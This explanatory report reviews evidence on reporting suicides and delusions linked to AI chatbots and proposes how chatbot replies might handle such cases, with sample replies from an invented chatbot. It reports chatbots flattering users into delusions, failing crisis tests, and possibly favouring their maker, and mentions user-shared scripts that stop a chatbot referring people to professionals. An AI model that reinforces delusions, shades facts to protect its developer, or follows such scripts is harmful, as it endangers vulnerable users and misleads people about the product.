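These figures come from a narrow sample. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, when families were suing AI companies, and were among the first 100 Google News results for each search, in English or French. That probably favours prominent stories, although those are also the most likely to affect readers. Chung and colleagues didn't compare the articles with ordinary suicide stories, so their review can't show whether journalists handle chatbot cases worse than other deaths.

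### The WHO recommendations and whether they work

The most widely used advice is WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), which the World Health Organization produced with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). It contains 14 recommendations. Journalists should say where to get help, give accurate facts about suicide, and report on people who coped with a crisis. They should take special care with celebrity deaths and bereaved interviewees, and recognise that the work may affect them too. They should not:

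- make a suicide the top story or repeat it unduly
- describe the method
- name the location
- sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide
- reduce a death to a single cause
- use sensational headlines
- use photographs, recordings or social media links
- report the details of a suicide note.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, by Simone Scotti Requena and colleagues, pooled 15 studies from 11 countries to find out whether such guidelines change anything. Fourteen of them compared articles published before and after guidelines came out. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that more articles followed the advice afterwards. For example, a ratio of 1.33 could mean that the share of articles leaving out the method rose from 45% to 60%.

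| Recommendation | Studies | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Don't reduce a death to one cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to get help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
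| Leave out suicide notes | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

The improvement in reporting on methods is the most valuable, because method details are the part of a story most clearly linked to further deaths. The evidence of improvement on single-cause explanations is weaker, because small studies reported suspiciously large improvements. None of the studies included a comparison country without guidelines, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

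Only three studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, looked at whether reporting guidelines affect the number of suicides. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11. In a country with as many suicides as the United States, a 3% fall would mean almost 1,500 fewer deaths a year. But the interval runs from about 7,800 fewer deaths to 5,400 more, so these studies don't show whether guidelines save lives.

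The largest fall in suicides followed the release of the Austrian guidelines in 1987. Scotti Requena and colleagues attribute this to cooperation with journalists. The fall was clearest in the regions where the guidelines' writers worked closely with the local press. In Canada, some journalists opposed the guidelines, and the results were better in Ontario than in the country as a whole.

Austria's better result may also have another explanation, because the pooled estimate compares its average suicide rates over periods of 17 or 18 years before and after the guidelines. Anything else that lowered suicide rates over those decades would make the guidelines look more effective. The differences between Austrian regions are better evidence than the national fall, because a nationwide trend should have affected all the regions. Several of the reviewers also worked on the guidelines or the studies,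 so their account of what went right is well informed but not independent.

If cooperation is what matters, publishing a document isn't enough. In Australia, journalists helped write the guidelines, and staff still follow up on breaches. Mindframe's *Impact report* (2025) records 207 occasions in the first half of that year when outlets were told that an article didn't follow the guidelines.

### Guidance written for chatbot cases

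The main guidelines for reporting suicide don't yet cover chatbots. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), published in June by the British helpline charity Samaritans, doesn't mention AI, even though the charity's February policy briefing, *AI Chatbots* (2026), had raised "serious concerns" about the safety of these products. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Ethical reporting guidelines for media* doesn't mention AI either, nor does *Reporting on Suicide* (2025), which RTDNA, an American association of broadcast journalists, revised that November. *Suicide and The Role of The Media* (Niederkrotenthaler and Reidenberg, 2026) still refers journalists to the 2023 WHO recommendations.

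The Associated Press updated the AI chapter of its widely used stylebook in May 2026. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists three new entries, "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding", none of which helps a reporter cover a lawsuit over a death.

No organisation seems to have published a set of rules for reporting on a death or delusion linked to a chatbot. The Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ), an American professional body, has come closest. It held a webinar on responsible reporting in September 2025, announced in *AI chatbots and mental health* (AHCJ, 2025). AHCJ's *5 avenues to continue reporting on AI chatbots and mental health* (2025) suggests, among other story ideas, interviewing people who find chatbots helpful. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Communicating about AI Chatbots and Mental Health* offers advice for health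 officials.

### Which advice carries over

The table below rates advice that such rules might contain. "Supported" means studies of suicide coverage or suicide prevention messages directly support the advice. "Extrapolated" means the advice is based on a comparison with something researchers have studied, and "unsupported" means there is no good evidence that it would prevent harm.

| Advice | Rating | Basis |
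|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method, including any that the chatbot discussed | Supported | Deaths by a method rise after publicity about it |
| Avoid prominent or repeated coverage of a death, and keep "suicide" out of the headline | Supported | Newspaper stories linked to clusters of youth suicides were more prominent and explicit |
| Report on people who came through a suicidal crisis | Supported | Such stories reduced suicidal thoughts in trials |
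| Report on people who recovered from a delusion | Extrapolated | Two men are known to have recognised themselves in such a story |
| Say where to get help | Extrapolated | Calls rose after a hit song publicised a crisis line, but an Austrian study found no benefit from helpline numbers in articles |
| Leave out how a user got around a chatbot's safeguards | Extrapolated | This resembles publicising a new method |
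| Leave out chat messages about dying | Extrapolated | They resemble suicide notes |
| Don't present the chatbot as the only cause | Extrapolated | Readers with similar experiences may identify with the person who died |
| Leave out the product's name | Unsupported | A chatbot isn't a method, and readers need the name |
| Keep "AI psychosis" out of headlines | Unsupported | In experiments, labels changed what people called their distress but not their symptoms |

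The rule about prominence and headlines has the weakest support of the first three. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied youth suicide clusters and looked at features of coverage that tend to occur together, such as front-page placement, photographs and the word "suicide" in the headline, so their research can't show how much difference the word alone makes.

All three supported rules concern suicide, so a front-page story about a man who thought he had discovered new mathematics, and who was never suicidal, wouldn't break any of them. The better argument for some of the other rules is that they can make a story more accurate, even if they don't make readers safer.

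### Chat transcripts

WHO advises against publishing "suicide notes, final text messages and similar texts", even when they are already public. Someone's last messages to a chatbot fall under this guidance, which is meant to avoid romanticising the death and to stop vulnerable readers from identifying with the person who died.

Publishing a chatbot transcript may be riskier than publishing a suicide note. A transcript can include details of a method or the chatbot's arguments for dying, which are tailored to someone in despair. Readers may also be using the same chatbot. But no study has measured the effect of publishing transcripts, and the rule against publishing notes rests more on reasoning than on research that separates the effect of a note from that of the rest of the story.

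The case for publishing transcripts is that they show what the chatbot did. If a family says that a chatbot encouraged their son and the company says that it urged him to get help, readers need the messages to judge between the two accounts. The Wall Street Journal's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The dangerous consequences of chatbot delusions*, argues that similarities across a large set of chats pointed to a risk in the product's basic programming rather than isolated incidents. Published messages can also help the company. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* concludes from the messages in the fourteen-year-old's case that the chatbot had, if anything, discouraged suicide when it came up.

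Excerpts are poor evidence, however, because someone has chosen them. ArnoldIT's *Un-Aliving Violates TOS and Some Linguistic Boundaries* (2025), which summarises an Ars Technica report, says OpenAI's lawyers accused the sixteen-year-old's parents of selecting the most damaging logs. Even if the last messages are chosen honestly, they leave out how the conversation got there. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn interviews the journalist Laura Reiley, whose daughter's chats began with recipes and fitness and gradually moved towards life coaching.

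The best solution is to report what the chatbot did without reprinting what it said about dying. To judge the product, readers need to know whether the user told the chatbot that he was suicidal, how it responded, and how often it suggested other help. A reporter can describe this in plain words. A newspaper could also ask independent clinicians to count such replies in a complete log, as Moore and colleagues did. It could then tell readers who supplied the log and whether anything was missing.

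Counts can cause problems too. In *Ethics, Info, Tech*, Currier reproduces a December 2025 Washington Post headline that named a suicide method and gave the number of times it came up in a teenager's chats, alongside the number of suicide warnings. Readers learn something about ChatGPT's safeguards from the number of warnings. The Post could have left the other count out of the headline, or reported it in the article as the number of times the chatbot discussed methods.

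Journalists need to take the same care with court filings as with inquests. Samaritans tells them that the details a coroner needs are often unsuitable for a wider audience, and the same applies to the full transcript a judge needs.

In stories about delusions, a few short quotations of the chatbot's flattery are worth printing. Flattery is much less dangerous to print than an argument for suicide, and seeing it in print can help readers who have received the same flattery, as Allan Brooks's story helped the Ohio engineer. Reporters should still leave out any prompt that would let readers bring up the same persona in their own chatbot.

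### Causes taken from lawsuits

In March 2026, Reuters posted the headline "Lawsuit says Google's Gemini AI chatbot drove man to suicide" (embedded in Stuff, 2026). The words "Lawsuit says" make the headline accurate, but readers still come away with the explanation that one thing drove a man to his death. "Alleged" has the same limitation, because readers learn from it that someone disputes the cause, but not that there may be several causes.

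Suicide always involves many factors, according to WHO. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* goes further and argues that nobody should be confident that a chatbot caused a suicide, because even experts who treat patients directly often can't predict one. This is a good reason for doubt, but it is equally a reason not to be confident that the chatbot made no difference.

In *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, an essay for Techdirt, Miers (2026) complains that coverage focuses on the chatbot and ignores earlier warning signs. Her main example is an episode of John Oliver's television show that described methods and called ChatGPT a "suicide bot". She is right that reporters should ask why nobody acted on the earlier signs. But those signs don't clear the company, because a product can be at fault even when it is one cause among several, and the chatbot's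 responses may have mattered more if the person was already suicidal.

Reporters also need to treat the company's explanation as a claim. OpenAI's lawyers say the sixteen-year-old had had suicidal thoughts since he was eleven and that his medication made them worse. Reporters who repeat this without checking it would replace the family's single-cause explanation with the company's, and would publish a dead child's medical history on the word of the company his parents are suing. They could also make the death seem inevitable, which the guidelines also try to avoid.

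RTDNA advises reporters to leave out theories about the cause. They can do that when covering most suicides, but not when covering a lawsuit about a possible cause. Reporters can instead say that the family believes the chatbot contributed, include the company's response, note if no court has ruled on the claim, and add that suicide usually has several causes. This should all come near the top because many readers won't finish the article.

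Claims about trends also need care. Stokel-Walker (2025) reasonably asks whether emerging cases are a warning of a larger hidden problem. But the article's headline, *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, presents an increase as fact, although nobody has a reliable count of such cases. A reporter can safely say that more families are suing, because lawsuits are easy to count.

### Naming the product

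WHO's advice against publishing the brand name of a drug used in a suicide is a weak argument for withholding a chatbot's name. Naming the drug shows readers what to take, but hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT, so naming it gives readers almost no new information.

Leaving out the chatbot's name would also make the story less useful as a warning, because some chatbots endorsed delusions far more often than others in *DelusionEval*. Reporters should also give the version and the dates where they can, since a story about GPT-4o that mentions only "ChatGPT" may mislead people who use a later model.

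Naming chatbots can also mislead readers about which is the most dangerous. ChatGPT appeared in 51 of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues studied, but it is by far the best-known chatbot, so the count doesn't show that it is the most dangerous. News organisations should disclose any business ties to the company they name, as The Washington Post did with its OpenAI partnership in the explainer that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried.

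A reporter has one good reason to withhold a service's name. If the service is little known and readily discusses suicide methods, naming it may lead a suicidal reader to it. The reporter could give the name to regulators and wait to publish it until the company has fixed the problem.

Journalists can name the AI product in a headline without using the word "suicide" or mentioning a method. Michigan Public did so in the headline of its 2026 story about the death of Reiley's daughter, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*.

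### "AI psychosis" in headlines

The label is short, and readers recognise it. Someone worried about a relative's chatbot use may well search for it. AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary* defines it as an altered mental state involving paranoia and delusions that can follow intense chatbot use. But the symptoms listed there include lack of sleep and feeling stuck in a feedback loop, which many people without delusions also experience.

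Rebecca Ruiz, a reporter at Mashable, chose to use the term and explain it. She told AHCJ's Karen Blum that it can be "very sensational", and that she wanted readers to know that experts don't believe AI causes psychosis by itself. Her explanation helps people who read the article, but those who see only the headline are left with a term that sounds like a diagnosis, though no such diagnosis exists, and implies a cause that nobody has established.

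Wired tried to correct the term in a headline quoted by O'Toole, "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All", but this may not work well. WHO warns that when the media contrast myths about suicide with facts, people tend to remember the myths. Readers might similarly remember "AI psychosis" and forget the correction.

A headline such as "He spent three weeks believing ChatGPT had made him a genius" is more specific than one that uses the label "AI psychosis". Journalists can then use the label once in the article, in quotation marks, and explain that it isn't a diagnosis. Search engines will still find the article. The label is wrong for a suicide that involved no delusion.

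The argument against using the label in a headline is that it is inaccurate and may make people ashamed to ask for help. There is no evidence that it makes anyone ill, and an editor who keeps it isn't endangering readers the way an editor who prints a method is.

### Journalists' objections

Some journalists object to outsiders telling them how to do their job. When Samaritans asked newspapers in 2020 not to put suicides on the front page, the British press regulator IPSO passed the advice on but said prominence was a matter for editors, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *‘Don’t splash on suicides’, mental health charity urges editors*. Samaritans now says its guidelines are advisory and not meant to limit press freedom. The experience of Austria and Canada suggests that having journalists help write the guidelines is a more practical way to address the objection.

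A more serious objection is that suicide guidelines are written as if there were no one to hold to account. Editors who play down these deaths may protect the companies involved. Samaritans advises against linking to earlier suicide stories or implying a connection between deaths, but such a connection may be the evidence that a product is faulty. This objection is largely right, and RTDNA itself warns that less coverage doesn't simply mean less harm.

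Journalists should keep their investigation of a company separate from the details of the deaths. A newspaper can put the company's failures on its front page and say how many families are suing, without retelling how each person died. It can also return to the story when there is news about the product, such as a court ruling or a failed safety test, instead of whenever a new detail about a death emerges.

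Nobody has shown that guidelines reduce suicides, but some rules restrict reporting much less than others. A story loses almost nothing by leaving out the suicide method, so even a modest chance of saving a life justifies the omission. Editors can reasonably ask for better evidence before accepting a complete ban on quoting transcripts, because it could hide a company's wrongdoing.

An article that repeats details from a public court filing still makes a difference, although people often argue that it doesn't. Few vulnerable teenagers read court filings, and a newspaper brings the details to people who would never have looked for them.

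Miers argues that generic referrals to a helpline can seem dismissive, and quotes people who had bad experiences when they called. Her criticism is mostly about chatbots that respond to a confession with a phone number. It applies less to a newspaper article, where the number takes up one line and doesn't end a conversation.

### A story rewritten

This invented story about an invented chatbot breaks most of the rules. The words in parentheses stand for details that are unsafe to print.

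> AI PSYCHOSIS: Twisted chatbot drove young dad to suicide
>
> A devoted father of two took his own life by (method) after the Marlo chatbot brainwashed him, a bombshell lawsuit has revealed. Minutes before he died, it told him: (final message). He is the latest victim of a growing epidemic of AI deaths.

A safer and more accurate version might read:

> Family sues over Marlo chatbot's replies to man who later died
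>
> The family of a 34-year-old man who died by suicide in March is suing the company behind Marlo, a chatbot he had used for four months. They argue that Marlo encouraged his false beliefs and contributed to his death. The company denies this, and no court has ruled. Suicide usually has several causes, and his sister says he had also been sleeping badly and had lost touch with friends. Two psychiatrists who read his complete chat log for this newspaper found that he mentioned suicide in 41 conversations and that Marlo suggested outside help in three of them. In the US, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 at any time.

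The changes are:

- The headline drops "suicide" and "AI psychosis", and reports the lawsuit instead of the family's conclusion. It keeps Marlo's name so that other users and their relatives know which product the story is about.
- "Drove" and "brainwashed" become "contributed", which is what the family argues. The company's denial follows immediately.
- The method is gone, and nothing replaces it.
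- The psychiatrists' count replaces the final message. It says more about Marlo's safeguards, because it covers four months instead of a few minutes.
- The sister's account shows that the chatbot wasn't the only thing happening in his life. It doesn't include a diagnosis or suggest that his death was inevitable.
- "Devoted father of two" becomes his age, because a struggling young father might identify with him. AFSP recommends writing about the person's life, so a later paragraph could describe what he was like.
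- "Epidemic" goes because nobody has counted these deaths. If other families are suing the same company, the story can say how many.
- The helpline comes in the opening paragraph, since WHO prefers it at the beginning of a story to the end.

The new version is less dramatic and would probably attract fewer readers. Readers would also have to trust two psychiatrists about messages that readers can't see. The newspaper could reduce that problem by publishing the psychiatrists' names and how they counted and, with the family's permission, letting other researchers check the log.

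## What guidance for model outputs follows from the evidence

Nobody checks a chatbot's reply before the user reads it, whereas an editor can check a news story before publication. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how the model should talk about these cases and train it accordingly.

### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. One rule, "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania", has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. The *Model Spec* also requires a model to tell a user at risk that there are people who can help, and to urge anyone in imminent danger to get help immediately. The model should do the same when a user only hints at suicide, for example by suggesting everyone would be better off without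 them.

OpenAI's rule covered only self-harm until October 2025, when the company extended it to delusions and mania, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Models should acknowledge what the user feels without reinforcing an unfounded belief. The same update added a rule against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In December, OpenAI added principles for teenagers, under which models should take "extra care" with self-harm and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

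In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The rule on self-harm and delusions probably survived in substance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the two versions similar in practice.

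OpenAI doesn't appear to have a rule about discussing reported cases of harm linked to chatbots. None of the Model Spec changes it listed between September 2025 and August 2026 concerns them. The closest is an August 2026 clarification about false or unsupported premises, which would apply if a user asked why ChatGPT had "killed" someone. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Questions about reported deaths and delusions would make better examples.

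Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models, emphasises character and virtue, whereas Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as rules of action. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgment, which should help with questions nobody foresaw but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a particular reply broke a rule.

US states have begun to require protocols for users in crisis. Moen (2026) counts two such laws in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review of published tests that appears on an app company's website. These protocols help suicidal users, but they don't cover what to tell a parent or a curious reader.

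Written rules also don't guarantee good replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Moen cites a test in which none of 29 mental health chatbots fully met a standard for responding to a crisis. In another test Moen cites, a health chatbot showed its crisis banner in response to only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts.

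### Advice written for friends

A chatbot replies to one person, who may have just confided in it, so advice for friends may suit it better than rules for newspapers. *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023) offers such advice to people aged 12 to 25 who talk about self-harm and suicide online.

They suggest that a friend who decides to respond should explain exactly what caused the worry, let the person describe their feelings in their own words, and end by encouraging them to call a helpline or see a professional. Friends should not compare the person's distress with anyone else's. When friends talk about someone who has died, they should share only what they know to be true, correct false information, and avoid blaming the death on one event.

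The advice against comparisons is especially useful for chatbots, because a suicidal user who asks about a reported death may be looking for one.

Other parts of the guide suit chatbots less well. A friend can say "I care about you", phone the person's family and visit the next day. A chatbot that claims to care may deepen an attachment that is already part of the problem, and it usually can't send anyone to check on the person. Thorn and colleagues also tell young people not to interact with suicide hoaxes, since that can spread them on social media. A private answer doesn't spread a hoax, so a chatbot should tell a worried teenager that there is no good evidence the "Blue Whale" game was real.

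A panel of young people and a panel of suicide prevention experts agreed on the main items in the guide. The evidence that it works is limited. Thorn and colleagues cite a feasibility study and a pilot, which looked at whether young people found the programme acceptable and what it might achieve, but neither can show that it prevents suicides.

The sample replies below are for Marlo, the invented chatbot from the rewritten news story. They use American crisis numbers, which a real chatbot would adapt to the user's country.

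### A curious reader asks about a reported death

Suppose a user with no sign of distress asks Marlo about the man whose family is suing its maker.

> A 34-year-old man who had used Marlo for four months died by suicide in March. His family is suing the company that makes me, so you may want to check my account against the news reports. They argue that Marlo encouraged his false beliefs and contributed to his death. The company denies this, and I found no court ruling when I searched just now. Two psychiatrists read his full chat log for a newspaper. He mentioned suicide in 41 conversations, and Marlo suggested outside help in three of them. Suicide usually has several causes, and his sister says he was also sleeping badly and had lost touch with friends. If any of this is similar to what you're going through, you can tell me, or call or text 988 at any time.

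The reply answers the question, including the part that embarrasses the company. Marlo should search first, because a court may have ruled since its training ended.

It leaves out the method, the place and the man's last messages, as a newspaper should. Unlike a newspaper's readers, a user can ask a follow-up question, and Marlo would have to leave these details out of that answer too. It can say that it is omitting them because such details put some people at risk.

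The evidence for leaving out the method is good. The rest of the advice is an extrapolation from research on news reports.

### A parent asks for warning signs

A mother says that her 17-year-old son talks to a chatbot every night, and asks what she should look out for.

> Long hours alone don't tell you much. I'd worry more if he is sleeping far less, avoiding his friends, or seems unusually high or low. I'd also take it seriously if he says the chatbot is conscious, has chosen him for something, or is the only one who understands him. It would help to ask what he and the chatbot talk about, and to hear him out before you disagree. If he believes things that clearly aren't true, he needs to see a doctor within days, even if you think the chatbot is to blame. If he has hardly slept for several nights, the call to a doctor needs to happen today. You can also ask him directly whether he is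 thinking about suicide. Asking won't put the idea in his head. If he is in immediate danger, he needs emergency help through 911.

Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend teaching families early warning signs such as social withdrawal and mood changes. They also want clinicians to check whether heavy AI use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or acute stress, and to help patients limit their AI use and get proper sleep. These recommendations come from case reports and expert judgment. Nobody has tested how well the signs distinguish a teenager who is becoming ill from one who is tired and moody. Many healthy teenagers show one or two of them.

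The reply includes advice to see a doctor even if the mother blames the chatbot, because deleting the app won't treat a first episode of schizophrenia. The advice to ask about suicide has the best support, which comes from randomised trials.

The mother doesn't need a detailed account of another teenager's death, and reading one might frighten her into taking her son's phone before she has talked to him. She also shouldn't rely on the company to warn her. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that the product's alerts hadn't worked.

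### A user who may be delusional asks "is this AI psychosis?"

The right answer depends on what the user has already said. If he has only read an article and wonders what the term means, Marlo should define it and stop there. He needs a different answer if he has said that he is sleeping three hours a night and that Marlo has chosen him to deliver a message.

> I can't diagnose you, and "AI psychosis" isn't a medical diagnosis. But I'm concerned that you've slept about three hours a night this week and that you believe I chose you to deliver a message. I didn't choose you. I'm a program that tends to agree with people, and I went along with this idea when I should have questioned it. Chatbots have told other people that they were chosen too. I'd like you to stop talking to me for tonight and call your sister, who you said is usually up late. I'd also like you to show her this conversation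 and see a doctor tomorrow about both the sleep and the message.

Marlo gives its reasons in the user's own words, as #chatsafe advises, and mentions other cases only to give the one fact that might make him doubt his belief. It also admits that it helped build the belief, as Nicholls and colleagues suggest. The sister matters because she can disagree with him tomorrow, when he may have dismissed tonight's doubts.

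Marlo should not tell him that asking the question proves he is well. ChatGPT made roughly that mistake with the man who asked it about mania. Marlo should also avoid the debate about machine consciousness and stories in which someone died. If he replies that the company is forcing Marlo to deny the truth, more argument is unlikely to help, but Marlo can again suggest that he show someone the conversation.

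Marlo should steer him to a doctor more urgently the more ill he seems. A man with one odd theory who sleeps and goes to work may need only a sceptical friend. In OpenAI's classification of mental health conversations, an isolated delusion is similarly a less severe signal than psychosis or mania.

There is good reason for a model not to affirm a user's delusion, but advice on what else it should say is guesswork based on a few people's recoveries and tests with fictional users. That advice could fail with a user who has no doubts about the delusion.

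### A user at risk of suicide asks about a case

A user says she can't see a reason to get through the week. An hour later, she asks what the man in the Marlo case was feeling before he died.

> I'm going to leave his story for now, because I'm worried about you. Earlier you said you couldn't see a reason to get through the week. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it today, call 911, or call or text 988 and stay on the line. I'm a machine, so I can't come and sit with you. Who could be with you, or on the phone with you, for the next hour?

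Marlo doesn't describe the man's feelings, because the user may recognise them as her own. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot protects anyone by declining to discuss a case. There is much better evidence that a chatbot can safely ask about suicide.

The short questions follow advice from the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whom Frances (2025) interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*. Whiteside explains that a person in a suicidal crisis thinks mostly about escaping pain and can't easily remember having coped before. A chatbot should therefore find out how urgent the danger is, help the user get through the next ten minutes, and push harder for human contact as the distress increases. It should also keep reminding the user that it is a machine. This advice is expert opinion, informed by Whiteside's research and her own experience of suicidal thoughts.

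OpenAI's sample reply to a user who asks about suicide methods is longer and more general than Marlo's. It offers sympathy, the 988 number and a chance to talk, but it doesn't ask whether the user is in danger now. The advantage of Marlo's reply is that Marlo can use the user's answer to decide what to do next.

If she says she isn't in immediate danger, Marlo could tell her about a real person who had similar thoughts and recovered, including what helped. Trials of such stories give this more support than anything Marlo could say about the man who died. Marlo must not make the person up. If she still wants to know about the case, Marlo can confirm in a sentence that he died and that his family is suing. If Marlo refuses even that, she may go to a website that gives every detail.

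Some users try to prevent this kind of reply. Whiteside describes scripts that people share online to create an AI "therapist" that never mentions professionals. Such instructions should not override a rule at the top level of OpenAI's Spec, and Marlo's rule would need the same protection.

### A writer wants help with an article or story

A journalist pastes in a draft about the lawsuit and asks Marlo to make the opening stronger. The draft includes the method and the man's final exchange with the chatbot.

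> I've moved the psychiatrists' finding to the top because it is the strongest evidence you have about the product. Could you check the numbers against their report? I left out the method and his last messages because they could put some readers at risk, and the case against the company doesn't depend on them. I also changed "drove him to suicide" to "contributed to his death", which is what the lawsuit alleges. You still need a response from the company. I'm made by that company, so I suggest having someone else check that I haven't softened anything.

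Marlo gives the journalist real help with a story that could damage its maker. A refusal would protect the company more than it would protect readers.

The journalist's request is hard to judge under OpenAI's Spec. Models should generally agree to translate, summarise or edit sensitive material that a user provides, as long as they add nothing dangerous. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has the text gains little from an edited version. But thousands of other people will read the published article. This exception also doesn't override OpenAI's separate rules, and it is unclear whether polishing a description of a method would count as enabling self-harm. A model should therefore treat text meant for publication more strictly than a private translation.

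In fiction about suicide, Marlo can help with what a character feels, what the people around her miss, and how they live afterwards, but it should leave the method vague. A suicidal user may claim to be writing a novel. Leaving out the method makes the scene safer whoever asked for it, so Marlo doesn't have to guess who is telling the truth. If the "character" has the user's job, flat and recent breakup, Marlo should still respond to the sign that the user may be at risk.

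The evidence for this is weaker for fiction than for news, and nobody has tested whether writers accept such edits or put the details back.

### What caution costs

A developer worried about lawsuits might train its model to refuse any question about chatbot-related deaths or delusions. That would withhold the warning from the people most likely to need it. James and Chad Nicholls recognised themselves in another man's story, which a user who gets a refusal can't do. A refusal may also suggest that the company has something to hide.

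OpenAI has moved away from plain refusals in general. In September 2025 it changed its Spec to favour "safe completion", in which the model helps as much as it safely can and is open about where it stops.

Adding a crisis number to every answer also has a downside, though a smaller one. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a reported death, 100 of them are at risk of suicide, and the chatbot recognises 70 of those from what they have said. If it gives the number only when it sees a sign of risk, 30 people at risk don't get it. Giving the number to everyone would reach those 30, but also 9,900 people who don't need it.

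Adding one line with a helpline number to the end of a first answer is a small interruption and worth it to reach the 30, although nobody knows how many of them would call. The drawbacks grow if the line appears under every reply, because users will learn to skip it, or if the number replaces an answer. It is probably best to give the number once when suicide first comes up, and again whenever the user seems to be at risk. That goes a little further than the practice OpenAI describes, in which ChatGPT directs people to help when they express suicidal intent.

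The company's interests are a harder problem, because some of the rules that protect readers also help a company defend itself in court. For example, "Suicide usually has several causes" is true, and suicide prevention experts want people to hear it, but a company's lawyers would also want a jury to hear it. A chatbot could follow every rule of safe messaging and still mislead users by repeating that sentence and leaving out what the product did. The Marlo replies therefore include both that sentence and the count from the chat log.

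In a description of the Spec from before the October 2026 revision, OpenAI listed "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate" as one of three goals, along with empowering users and preventing serious harm. This may only mean obeying the law and keeping the public's trust, but a model could also learn from it to judge OpenAI too leniently. There is no evidence that ChatGPT does this, and a company could just as easily train a model to exaggerate the harm done by a rival's product.

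Developers can reduce the conflict by having the model disclose the conflict, as Marlo does, and by publishing the rule the model follows. Disclosure alone isn't enough, because a user who has been told about a bias still can't tell which facts are missing.

### How to test a rule

OpenAI uses other models to grade replies in its safety tests. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it reported a score called "not_unsafe", based on whether a reply contains anything the company's policies forbid. The tests covered emotional reliance and signs of delusions, psychosis and mania. A model that refused every question about a reported case could get a perfect score, so a good test also needs to score whether the reply included what it should have.

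Testers should ask each question both in a new conversation and after weeks of real or simulated messages, because some models behave worse late in a long conversation. To check for bias, they can invent a case and change only which company's chatbot is involved. If ChatGPT mentions the failed safeguards when the chatbot in the case is Gemini, but talks about the many causes of suicide when it is ChatGPT, the rule has not prevented bias.

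None of this would show what the replies do to people. Each situation needs an outcome in users too:

| Who asks | What to check in the reply | What to measure in people |
|---|---|---|
| Curious reader | Correct facts, no method, the same account whichever company is involved | Mood, and what they believe about the cause a week later |
| Parent | Warning signs, advice to see a doctor | Whether they talked to the child and sought an assessment |
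| User who may be delusional | No support for the belief, a specific person to contact | Sleep, hours of chatbot use, strength of the belief, contact with a clinician |
| User at risk of suicide | A direct question, a crisis line, no comparison with the person who died | Suicidal thoughts over the next week, and whether they contacted anyone |
| Writer | Useful edits, no added danger | What they published |

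The strongest design would randomly assign users to one of two rules. Users at risk of suicide would get the crisis line and the direct question in both groups, and the only difference would be whether the chatbot briefly discussed the reported case or set it aside. If 20% of one group contacted another person within a day, researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% in the other.

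A study comparing groups of users could not feasibly use suicide deaths as its outcome. If users died by suicide at the US rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 a year, the study would need more than 70 million people in each group to detect a 13% fall over one month. A few companies have that many users, but they have no record of which users died.

People who are losing touch with reality may be unable to give informed consent, so researchers should start with people who have recovered from a delusion. They could read the sample replies and say which ones they would have listened to, and at what point. Clinicians could then try the better replies with patients they see regularly who agree to take part.

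After that, a company could introduce the rule to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. Because its records can't show why someone stopped using the chatbot, researchers would have to interview a sample of users. They should work outside the company, with access to its records and the right to publish, because the company would have reason to hide a finding that a rule harms users. They should also decide in advance what result would stop the trial, such as a rise in suicidal thoughts among people who had just learned that their belief was false.
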